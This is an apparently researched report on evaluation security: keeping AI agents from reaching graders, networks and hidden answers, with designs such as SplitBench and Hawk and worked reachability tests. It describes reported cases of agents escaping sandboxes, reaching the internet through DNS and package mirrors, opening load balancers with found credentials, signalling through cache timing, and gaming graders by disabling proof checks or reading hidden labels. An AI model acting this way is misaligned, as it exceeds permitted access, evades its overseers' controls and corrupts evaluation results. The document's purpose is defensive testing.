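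Neither layer does much to prevent unintended use, because messages between agents can look like normal requests to a permitted service. The service that supplies stored web pages will need particular care. If other runs can see which pages an agent has requested, agents could communicate through their requests, much as they did through the mirror's folders. OpenAI could give each run its own copy of the service or hide every trace of other runs, but it hasn't published enough detail to show whether it does either.

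A case on 20 September showed that permitted services remained a problem after the July repairs. Once again, an agent looked for another route after its provided tool failed. It had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that the environment's DNS resolver forwarded queries to the outside and, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), used this path to question a public chatbot. The cause was a misconfiguration, not an unknown vulnerability.

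OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and someone had to stop the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then blocked the path at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types. The lookup limits address the excessive permission, and the second layer gives some protection if someone misconfigures the resolver again.

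OpenAI went further when it restarted frontier training on 1 October. It announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that this training and most evaluations now run without access to the live internet. Agents browse a stored "offline world" of web material instead. The separation isn't total, because OpenAI still needs some outside connections to operate and monitor its experiments. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

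The new environment has already had security gaps too. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, agents escaped from virtual machines. They also passed information to one another by changing what was in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and measuring how long the data took to load. This channel needs only shared hardware, so network isolation can't close it. OpenAI responded by making its monitoring look for agents that try to collaborate.

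## Passing work to a grader the agent cannot contact

The grader needs the agent's work, so one path between them has to stay open, however tightly the evaluator closes the network. A trusted program can collect the work after the agent has stopped, or copy it into a grader container that has no network. Alternatively, a grading service can run alongside the agent and accept submissions from it.

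| Design | Who starts the transfer | What may cross | What the agent can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection after the run | The trusted program, once the agent has stopped | Files that the task declares in advance | Nothing on the grading side |
| Grader container without a network | The trusted program, through an out-of-band channel | Files it copies and commands it runs | Nothing on the grading side |
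| Live grading service | The agent | Submissions in one direction, scores and sometimes logs in the other | The service, and any other open port at its address |

An evaluation can also collect the work after the run and test it in a container without a network, as SplitBench does.

### Collecting the work after the agent stops

*FDE-Bench* collects the declared files and destroys the agent's environment before grading. An agent in such a test gets no feedback and no second submission, so it can't learn about the grader by trial and error.

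Background programs can keep running after the model's last command, so an evaluation program should shut down the whole agent sandbox before grading. In OpenAI's July 2026 runs, programs that agents had left in their containers kept running during grading, and one of them reported how the grader started.

An agent that cannot contact the grader can still influence it through the files collected for grading. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agent submitted a source file that turned off one of Lean's essential checks and then gave an invalid proof. The grader ran in a separate environment, applied the agent's changes as the task specified, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave the run full marks. Stricter network restrictions would not have prevented this, because the setting was part of the declared submission.

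Other graders load submitted files in a format that can run code when loaded. Zheng and colleagues took notes on exploits whose cause fit none of their categories, and found this pattern in about a fifth of those notes. Such a grader lets the agent's code run after the agent has stopped, possibly where the expected answers are stored.

### A grader container without a network

Some graders need their own container, for example to hold hidden tests. Under Hawk, an evaluator can remove that container's network access and still use it, because METR's evaluation program communicates with it out of band, through the Kubernetes API. The grader therefore needs no network connection to the agent sandbox. If the grader and the sandbox must exchange data during the run, a trusted relay can pass it through the same channel, which gives the evaluator one place to restrict what passes between them.

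The Kubernetes API is also the orchestrator's control interface. An agent with access to it could enter the grader's container the same way the evaluation program does, even though the container has no network. This design therefore protects the grader only if the agent can't use the API.

The evaluation program also becomes a more attractive target. It processes the agent's output and can send commands to the containers, and METR leaves its outgoing connections open because the program has to call the model gateway and install packages. A bug in how the program processes output could give an agent far more access than its own sandbox allows.

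In one type of Hawk virtual machine, the grader has an open port. A small program in each pod listens for commands and files, and a network policy opens the port to the part of the cluster where the evaluation program runs. The grader's isolation therefore also depends on that policy.

### Grading services that run alongside the agent

A live service makes sense when the agent is supposed to improve its work in response to feedback. *WildRoadBench* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build a program that finds damage in aerial photographs of roads. An agent has five hours and can submit up to five versions of its program to a single endpoint outside its sandbox. The service runs each version on 1,061 hidden images and returns a single score between 0 and 1 for how well the program located the damage that experts had marked.

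In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), Peng, Ren and colleagues have agents improve a small language model and, in two of the five tasks, the software that connects it to its tools. The agent and the grader run in separate containers, and the agent has no external network access. The agent can ask the grader, through a controlled interface, to try out a version on validation tasks. These requests have no fixed limit, but they count against the agent's time budget of 16 or 24 hours. When the agent has chosen its final version, the grader runs it once on hidden test tasks and gives the agent no feedback.

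Both services have to run work that the agent produced. In WildRoadBench, the submitted program runs inside the grader's own process, which also holds the hidden labels in memory. The program could in principle read the labels and return them as its predictions. Liu and colleagues don't report such an attempt, but their design relies on nobody making one. It would be safer to run each submission in a separate container that has the images but not the labels.

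Scores can also reveal the answers. Suppose a grader holds the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns only the number that an agent got right. The agent can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the new score whether the change was correct. After about 100 submissions, it knows every answer without having solved any of the questions. If the grader returns a result for each question, one submission is enough.

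A limit on submissions makes this much harder. If WildRoadBench returns scores to four decimal places, each score has about 10,000 possible values, or roughly 13 bits of information. Five scores carry at most 66 bits, far too few to describe the positions of more than a thousand damaged areas. The 66-bit limit holds only if the score is the only information returned. It would not apply to a submitted program that could open a network connection or write to a shared file.

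WildRoadBench uses the same images for feedback and for the official score, and counts only the best submission, so even five submissions can distort a result. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.1676 on its fourth attempt and 0.0727 on its fifth, so its official score is 0.1676. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well a program would do on new images.

Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the test tasks out of the feedback loop. Their grader returns a score and a full record of the run for every validation task. This feedback is useful for finding faults, but giving it for a hidden test would be reckless. The rules forbid agents to train on the validation tasks or the records. An agent that broke this rule would mostly mislead itself about its progress, although it could also score higher on test tasks that resemble the validation tasks.

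On terminal tasks, the system that GPT-6 Astra selected solved 13 of 50 validation tasks and the one that Kimi K3 selected solved 12. On the hidden test, Astra's system scored 13.5% and Kimi's scored 22.4%, so reporting the validation scores as final results would have put the two in the wrong order. The reversal is weak evidence that Astra had fitted its system too closely to the feedback, since a lead of one task could easily be chance and the validation tasks came from a different benchmark.

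A live service also needs an open port, and other programs may listen on the same machine. If an egress rule allows traffic to the machine's address without naming the port, the agent can try every port and may reach an administration page, a database or the orchestrator's control interface. Liu and colleagues call the endpoint the sole channel between the sandbox and the grader. They describe the rest of the isolation mainly in terms of files and directories, so it's unclear what else on the grader's machine would accept a connection. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the grading service its own machine or network address.

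The one disqualified WildRoadBench run involved a copy of the hidden images that should not have been there, not the endpoint. An agent based on Claude Sonnet had failed to find suitable training data on the web, so it searched around its workspace and found the copy. It scored 0.5252, about three times the best legitimate result. Liu and colleagues have also released the same images with their labels for another part of the benchmark, which tests vision models directly. Since agents may search the web, a future agent could perhaps download the answers.

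### SplitBench: running the tests without the answers

A separate, clean container does not protect the score if the agent's code runs there beside the expected answers. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues moved the grader to a separate container and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker, which could read the grader's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

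SplitBench separates the program that runs the tests from the program that judges the results. One converted task asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". Grading proceeds as follows:

1. The agent edits the language's interpreter in its own container. It can try out expressions of its own, but these trials don't count.
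2. The agent's container stops, and SplitBench captures the work. It compares the directories meant for the agent's work with the original image and records which files changed. The capture environment has no network and executes nothing from the workspace.
3. SplitBench replays the work by copying the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original image.
4. For each test, or group of tests that belong together, SplitBench starts a new environment without a network. The Oracle, a trusted program that holds the expected answers, releases only the inputs, such as `"abcdef"[::2]`.
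5. A small program called the adapter runs the agent's interpreter on these inputs and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the declared format and stays within a size limit.
7. The Oracle compares the returned value with "ace" and decides whether the attempt passes.

The agent's code may take over the whole test environment, including the adapter, and can return any value. But it can't find the expected answer, "ace", there because that answer never enters the environment. The code receives the test inputs but has no network to send them over, and SplitBench destroys the environment after each test or group. If a test uses random inputs, they are generated from a secret number that the operator chooses, so even an agent that has read all the grading code can't predict them.

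Capturing only certain directories also prevents some older attacks, such as replacing the download utility that a grader later calls. The altered utility is outside the captured directories, so it isn't passed to the grader.

The Oracle still has to process data that hostile code may have written. In an early version of one task, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number in the submission, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. A reviewing agent found the flaw, and SplitBench now limits how much memory and time every Oracle can use. If a submission makes the Oracle crash or hang, the attempt fails.

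Like Harbor's separate grader, SplitBench can't judge a server that the agent left running, because only files make it through the capture.

### How the converted tasks performed

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, and succeeded with 180. Fourteen of the other 22 were Terminal-Bench tasks that SplitBench can't support by design, such as those that require a running process, special privileges or a certain speed. The remaining eight failed for practical reasons, such as their size. AI agents converted the tasks at a median cost of about $10 each, and other agents reviewed their work. The reviewers found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

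Houlamy and colleagues checked whether the conversions grade like the originals by having two agents attempt the tasks and sending the same files to both graders. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added broken ones, and only the original grader used them. In the last, a program behaved differently from run to run.

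The comparison left out five tasks whose original tests depend on something that copying the files doesn't preserve. It also left out seven attempts that SplitBench had wrongly rejected because they contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2%.

Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain passing scores without solving the tasks. It attempted each task twice, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of these 360 attempts. Of the 307 it completed, SplitBench rejected 243 and passed 64.

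| Cause of the pass | With a general description | With the grading code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 | A comment in the Oracle's code contained the answer |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 | A file with every number below ten million passed as a count of a dataset's tokens |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | Code that recognised bad input replaced the adapter's function and left the library unrepaired |
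| Answers already public | 7 | 5 | The agent hard-coded answers that it had recalled or found online |

Weak tests caused 47 of the 64 passes, spread over 34 tasks. Isolating the grader better can't correct a test that accepts wrong work, so these tasks need better tests. The three faked implementations reflect a related limit, because the Oracle receives the values the agent's code returns but no information about how the code produced them.

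The zero in the first row applies only to the grading steps. The campaign did not test the network boundary, because the attackers had instructions to leave the relay, the proxy and the host alone. The Oracle and the expected answers are both on the host, so an agent that gained control of the host's Docker daemon could read the answers. Separating the adapter from the Oracle would then no longer protect the score.

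During conversion, agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 successes are more informative than the zero, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only after it had rejected all the attacks on it.

SplitBench makes an exception to this separation in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, where it still relies on the original test runner's report on whether existing features work. An agent could forge that report, but it would still have to return correct values for the feature that the task asks for.

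A smaller campaign attacked the original graders directly. Claude's safeguards interfered with 264 of its 360 attempts, and the 96 it completed are too few for a general estimate. Of those 96, 71 passed without solving the task. Houlamy and colleagues graded the same files with SplitBench, which rejected 55 of the 71, mostly because the attacks relied on planted files or on control of the test software.

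### Six isolation measures compared

SplitBench combines several protections, so its results don't show which matters most. Zheng and colleagues give a better idea of this by comparing six isolation measures, treating each as if it were the only one in place. Their comparison covers 419 exploits across 178 versions of benchmark tasks.

The comparison covers seven kinds of weakness. Four concern the path to the score: hidden material, the grader's own property, undeclared work and untrusted scores. The fifth is information leaking into later runs. None of the measures helped with the other two, graders that treat a failure as a pass and tests that accept the wrong work.

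| Measure, used alone | Effect on the exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate grader environment with a declared handover | Removed 82–95% of the exposure on each of the four dimensions that concern the path to the score |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Achieved most of the same effect for hidden material |
| Running the agent under an account with few privileges | Removed about half of the exposure of hidden material and of the grader's property |
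| Making task files read-only | Removed about a third of the exposure of the grader's property |
| Restricting privileges and requests to the kernel | Removed 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network access | Removed 2% |

A separate grader was also the only measure that removed any exposure to undeclared work, untrusted scores or leaks into later runs. Even then, the agent could still reach some hidden material, for example through the public web or a mailbox or chat database that it needed for its task.

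The egress block did so little because nearly all of the collected exploits were local. Agents read files they should not have had, changed the test software or planted files where the grader would use them. Exceptions included the agent that downloaded hidden labels for a task about telecom records.

If a benchmark still grades inside the agent's container, these figures are a good reason to move the grader out before adding strict egress rules, because those rules alone would leave the most common exploits untouched. For evaluators who can't yet rebuild the whole test, hiding the grader's files is a sensible first step because it is simple and closes most of the leaks of hidden material.

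The comparison behind the 2% counts how many tasks a measure would have protected and weights them equally, so it doesn't show how dangerous a reachable control interface is. Because control of an orchestrator can affect every run on the machine, a rare opening of this kind can deserve more attention than a common one that affects a single task.

The collection also depends on which openings were available. Most agents had easier options inside their own containers, so few probably had reason to search the network. When evaluators close the local openings, agents that look for shortcuts may try the network more often. The o1 agent and OpenAI's agents in 2026 turned to the network when they couldn't finish their tasks in the intended way. A network restriction is therefore likely to be more useful once the grader has moved, which a comparison that tests each measure by itself can't show.

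An egress rule that blocks traffic to the internet may still leave the host reachable, so the control interface needs its own protection. Similarly, the large benefit of a separate grader depends on the declared handover being the only connection between the grader and the agent.

The collection contains two tasks in which an agent escaped through the software that controls its container. In the comparison, restricting privileges and kernel requests closed these openings, which account for that measure's entire 2%. Zheng and colleagues also built a scanner that checks a task's files for weaknesses before any agent runs. It missed an escape of this kind because the agent had reached the sandbox's control daemon, which appears in none of the task's files. An evaluator has to examine the running environment to find such an opening.

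## Testing the claim that the agent cannot reach it

Evaluators often write that an agent cannot contact its grader. Usually they are describing the network they meant to build, and nobody has tried to connect. The claim is wrong if any one of its five premises is false, and each of the five has turned out to be false in practice.

| Premise | How it failed | Test that would have exposed the failure |
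|---|---|---|
| The configuration closes the path | An early configuration of *FDE-Bench* exposed the grader's Docker socket to processes on the agent's side | Look for the socket from inside the agent sandbox |
| The platform enforces the configuration | An agent at the UK institute AISI bypassed a proxy by connecting directly | Connect from the sandbox without using the proxy |
| No permitted service forwards traffic | Agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a package mirror | Connect from the mirror to an outside site that supplies no packages |
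| The path stays closed for the whole run | Two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the mirror, agents were back on the internet | Repeat the mirror test after the repair and during the runs |
| The agent can't change any of this | Agents at OpenAI opened new public entry points to its research network | Try to create a harmless entry point with the credentials stored on each service the agent might take over |

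Reading a configuration file checks only whether the file is right. Trying to connect from the sandbox also checks whether the platform applies it. This helps because operators often don't know whether the file or the platform is at fault. In the o1 episode, trying to contact the Docker daemon from the agent's container would have exposed the problem in either case.

Permitted services are harder to test. The first agent that tried to reach the internet through OpenAI's package mirror failed, and a tester who had copied its attempt would have recorded the route as closed. Testing from the mirror itself is better, because it shows what an agent would gain by misusing the mirror, without the tester having to find the vulnerability first. The rebuilt mirror would have failed this test because it could still contact more than package registries.

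The new entry points were load balancers, which pass incoming traffic to internal machines. OpenAI reports that agents created them on 19 July using credentials they had found after taking over a Kubernetes cluster, and that this potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. Testing outgoing connections would not have detected this, because the change affected incoming ones.

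A configuration can also be wrong because two organisations misunderstand each other. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Valverde's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) reports that a configuration error had left internet access available and that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

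The claim can be less certain than any one premise it depends on. If an evaluator is 95% sure of each of the five premises, and they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%.

### Testing from the agent's position

The evaluator should test reachability from inside a sandbox launched exactly as for a real run, with the same image, network settings, user account and credentials. A test from the host proves little, because traffic from the host takes different routes and is subject to different firewall rules.

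Since platforms interpret the same settings differently, a test on a laptop doesn't show what the agent can reach on a cluster. A test of one task may not even apply to another task in the same evaluation. Some deployments of Hawk normally run strict sandboxes in small virtual machines, but METR notes that a sandbox with a storage volume runs instead on gVisor, a program that stands in for the host's kernel. The two can handle network traffic differently, so an evaluator who uses both needs to test each.

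The test also needs to run with the agent's privileges and credentials. If the agent has root access in its container and the test runs under an ordinary account, file permissions may block the test from a socket the agent could use. Agents left their first notes on OpenAI's mirror using a login they had been given for installing packages, and a test without that login might have found nowhere to write.

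The test should try to reach the host at each of its addresses, the orchestrator's control interface, the grader, the cloud metadata service, another run's sandbox and the public internet. It should try each destination by both name and address. A failed name lookup is no protection, because an agent can find addresses by scanning the network. Names still need testing because a proxy may accept one and forward the request to a machine that the sandbox can't contact directly. If IPv6 is enabled, the test has to cover IPv6 addresses too.

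### When "closed" and "open" are both wrong

A connection can fail for reasons unrelated to isolation. The sandbox may lack the program the test uses, someone may have mistyped the address, or the grader may not have started yet. A busy machine can also answer too late. In *FDE-Bench*, two checks that tasks must pass before release failed when the host was short of memory and passed when it was idle. A test with any of these faults reports every destination as closed.

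Evaluators can rule out most of these causes by pairing each refusal with two connections that must succeed. To show that the test works, they should connect from the sandbox to something the agent is allowed to use, by the same method and at about the same time. They should also connect to the forbidden destination from a trusted position to show that it was running.

A network audit for *FDE-Bench* includes such a pair of tests. The agent's proxy allowed a connection to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and blocked one to GitHub. Together, the results show that the proxy was working and filtering by destination, but not whether the agent could reach the grader or the host.

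Before the same benchmark admits a new task, a reference solution must pass the task's hidden checks and three deliberately worthless submissions must fail them. If a check crashes, the benchmark records an error, never a pass. A reachability test also needs a separate error result, because someone should investigate the cause of a crash.

A port scan can also report closed ports as open. In some of Hawk's sandboxes, a relay accepts each connection before the proxy behind it has contacted the destination, so METR warns that a scan will show every port as open. Name lookups there return a stand-in address whether or not the host exists. A very large scan can also report open ports as closed, because the proxy tracks only 8,192 destinations at a time and refuses new ones beyond that.

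The evaluator can avoid both errors by basing the result on a reply that only the real destination could give. One way is to put a listener at each forbidden address, on the same port as the real service, and have it return a random string. If the string arrives in the sandbox, the path is open. The listener should also record what it receives, because an agent might only need to send a message, and a message can get through even if the reply doesn't.

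METR gives similar advice for testing whether an agent can break out of its container. Some interfaces that are locked in an ordinary container appear open under gVisor, but they are imitations that never touch the host. Evaluators should therefore judge whether the agent reached the host, not whether it could see something that looked dangerous.

### A worked test table

Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking task on one Linux host. The agent sandbox and the target share an internal Docker network, and the grader is on a separate network. A firewall rule blocks the host's login service, but no rule covers the Docker daemon, which listens on every network interface. Every destination has a name, but the host's name doesn't resolve inside the sandbox.

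The evaluator tries each destination once by name and once by address. The last column shows the same attempts from a trusted position.

| Destination | Expected from the sandbox | Observed from the sandbox | Observed from a trusted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 answers | 2 answers | Not needed |
| Host's login service | 2 refusals | 2 refusals | 2 answers |
| Docker daemon | 2 refusals | **1 refusal, 1 answer** | 2 answers |
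| Grader | 2 refusals | 2 refusals | 2 answers |
| Cloud metadata service | 2 refusals | 2 refusals | 2 answers |
| Listener in another run's sandbox | 2 refusals | 2 refusals | 2 answers |
| Public website | 2 refusals | 2 refusals | 2 answers |

The test makes 14 connections from the sandbox and 12 from the trusted position, and 25 of the 26 results are as expected. The exception is that the daemon answers at its address when contacted from the sandbox, which is the same kind of fault that let the o1 agent take control of its environment. The 96% pass rate is misleading because this one fault lets the agent control every container on the host.

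If the evaluator had left out the row for the daemon, all 22 remaining results would have been as expected. That row would be easy to leave out, because the table already has a row for the host and that row passes. But a host can run many services, and a refusal from one doesn't show that the others are unreachable. Testing only by name would also have missed the fault, because all 13 of those results were as expected.

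The row for the target is just as important. Suppose the sandbox image lacks the program that makes the connections, so every attempt from the sandbox fails. The table then shows all 12 expected refusals, and only the two missing answers from the target reveal the problem. Without that row, the table would show 24 expected results out of 24 on a network that might be completely open. The row would also have revealed the other fault in the o1 episode, which was that the target never started.

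### Repeating the test

A passed test shows the state of the network only at the time of the test. Evaluators should repeat it after any change that could affect a route, such as a new version of the orchestrator, a different firewall program, an edited task file or a repaired service. Live probes check the isolation of *FDE-Bench* for every release, and the public repository includes them. Users can therefore run the probes on their own machines, where the benchmark may behave differently than it does on the developers'. The published results came from both a large server and a laptop, and the developers kept no complete record of which run used which machine.

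Some kinds of separation need less repeated testing than network isolation. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* keeps its grading files out of the agent's image by building the image from the visible workspace alone. An inspection of that image stays valid until the image changes. Network access depends on other machines and on rules outside the image, so it can change while every file in the task stays the same.

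Testing during a run is more awkward. The evaluation program could use an out-of-band channel to start the test inside the agent's own sandbox, so that it runs from the agent's position on the network. But an agent that controls the container could alter the test or its result, and could learn from the test where the forbidden systems are. Running the test in a second sandbox with the same settings and no agent avoids both problems, but it won't show changes the agent has made to its own environment.

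It therefore makes sense to combine a second sandbox with records kept outside both sandboxes. Hawk's egress proxy logs the requests it forwards and, up to a limit, those it refuses. METR describes this log as best effort and says it can lose records, so a missing entry doesn't prove that no request was made. The tests should also continue while the grader runs, because programs the agent left behind may still be active.

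### Refusing to start

Evaluation software can also refuse to run when a control is missing. The alternative is silent fallback, where the software replaces a setting it can't provide with another and continues. This is convenient in most programs but dangerous for isolation, because the run looks normal and still produces a score.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* avoids this by disabling the one combination of settings that would put its proxy inside a remote sandbox, instead of switching to another path. The protection covers only one known conflict, but it takes almost no effort and nobody has to remember it.

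Hawk applies the idea more widely at its strict level, which METR writes "never quietly runs without one of its controls". It rejects any task that turns off the network policies or requests internet access when the evaluation allows none. It also refuses to run if the installation has no hardened runtime and the evaluator hasn't specified one. The error message identifies the setting at fault.

Hawk does make some substitutions, such as switching to gVisor for sandboxes with storage volumes, but it logs the reason. If the evaluator has asked for the virtual machine by name, Hawk refuses such a sandbox instead of switching it. This seems a reasonable compromise, because substitution is acceptable for a default but not for an explicit request.

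When Hawk refuses an evaluation, it usually does so when the evaluation starts, not when someone submits it. In a large evaluation split among several workers, Hawk may refuse one part after others have begun. METR therefore recommends a small run first, and states that if that run starts, every control of the strict level is in place.

That assurance concerns whether the controls exist, but existing controls can still contain mistakes. If an evaluator allows the wrong host, the sandbox starts without an error. METR acknowledges that Hawk does not yet probe a sandbox for ways out before a run, or automatically validate the configuration before a cybersecurity evaluation. METR tells evaluators to generate the final settings before a sensitive run and confirm that the permitted domains and address ranges are the intended ones.

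When Hawk's egress proxy serves a sandbox, the domain list in the sandbox's own settings is empty, and the permitted hosts are in a separate proxy policy. Someone who checked only the sandbox's list might conclude that the agent could reach nothing. A short connection test would correct that mistake and would fit well into the small run that METR already recommends.

### Automated probers and tripwires

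After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said it was adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work as intended, and developing tools that use its own models to test the research environment. These tests are meant to cover supporting services and how systems are configured together, as well as individual controls. A test of the sandbox's network rules alone could have passed in July, because those rules allowed access to the mirror.

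OpenAI is also adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires". In security work, such a tripwire is usually a decoy, such as a fake password or a server with no real purpose. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so any contact is a warning. A tripwire can catch an agent on a route that the evaluator never thought to test, if the agent touches the decoy along the way. In a hacking evaluation, though, the agent may reasonably assume the decoy is part of the task, and the time it spends on it could lower its score.

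An alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue after the port-scan alert in June 2026. When an AI system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions raises a severe alert, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule would suit tripwires. The shutdown also needs testing, since the automatic shutdown failed in the September case.

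OpenAI's account is mostly a plan. It describes the autonomous testing as work under way and gives no figures on how often the probers run or what they have found. Still, this testing is the most ambitious of these approaches because it looks for unknown routes as well as checking known ones.

### What a passed test leaves open

A reachability test tries ordinary connections, so it won't reveal a vulnerability that lets a permitted connection be used for something else. OpenAI's mirror had several such vulnerabilities. Testing from the mirror itself won't find them either, but it limits the damage they can do.

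The test also covers only the routes on the list. In *FDE-Bench*, the agent submits instructions for building container images, and the grader follows them after the agent has stopped. The agent's network allowed only package registries, but these later builds had unrestricted internet access, so commands written by the agent could contact sites that the agent couldn't. Testing from the agent's sandbox would have missed this route. To cover it, an evaluator would have to repeat the test from where the grader builds the images. Testing from the sandbox also misses the route through tools that a model provider runs on its own servers.

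An agent may be better at finding routes than the person or program that checked for them. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested models in containers with deliberate weaknesses and found that the strongest one, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped at least once in every task. The models in the original experiments had never solved the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview also had a budget 40 times as large, so the improvement didn't come from the model alone. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of success with a given budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

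Their experiments also show that an automated attacker can fail for reasons other than the strength of the barriers. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model had crashed it during an exploit, so these failures reveal little about how strong the remaining barriers were. The models also found four ways out that the designers had not intended, including default login credentials in the virtual machine around the container. If the same designers had written a test table beforehand, it would probably have omitted these routes.

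The containers were deliberately weak, so the success rates don't predict how often an agent would escape from a well-configured sandbox. They do suggest that evaluators should retest when they use a stronger model or allow much longer runs, even if the network hasn't changed.

### How much testing is worth its cost

If each of the 12 refusals in the worked example takes five seconds to time out, the connection attempts add about a minute. Testing before each of 10,000 runs would take about 167 hours of sandbox time, but testing once for each configuration would take a few minutes. The greater burden is on the people who have to maintain the list of destinations, keep the listeners working and investigate false alarms. Users also learn to ignore a test that often fails for trivial reasons.

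Constant testing may be excessive for an evaluation with little at stake. A model that edits text files in a container without a network has few routes to test. Serious incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic found three in a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, according to Fortune (2026). But that number includes only cases in which a model went on to enter real systems. It doesn't show how many runs had internet access that the evaluators had not intended, or how many scores this affected. Anthropic also did the review after the runs, and a test beforehand could have exposed the open connection.

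A programming benchmark can be "low-risk" in the sense that it endangers no one outside the test, and still produce a worthless score if the agent can read the answers. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* publishes its hidden tests and reference solutions, so an accidental internet connection could let the agent read them even when the task is to fix a spreadsheet.

Evaluators could instead apply the strictest isolation everywhere and test less, but that can slow agents down. In a METR test, a loop started about 35 programs a second on one of Hawk's hardened networks and about 410 on a less restricted one. An agent with a time limit could get less done for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR keeps a less strict isolation level for tasks that can't run at the strict one.

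For most evaluations, it seems enough to run the full table when the configuration changes and a short version before each batch, with one row each for the target, the control interface and the grader. Tests during the run, decoys and automated attackers are worthwhile mainly when the agent is good at hacking, when many agents share services, or when the result will inform a decision about releasing a model. An evaluator who can't run even the short version can still say that they don't claim network isolation, as Singh did for *DreamBench-SWE*.
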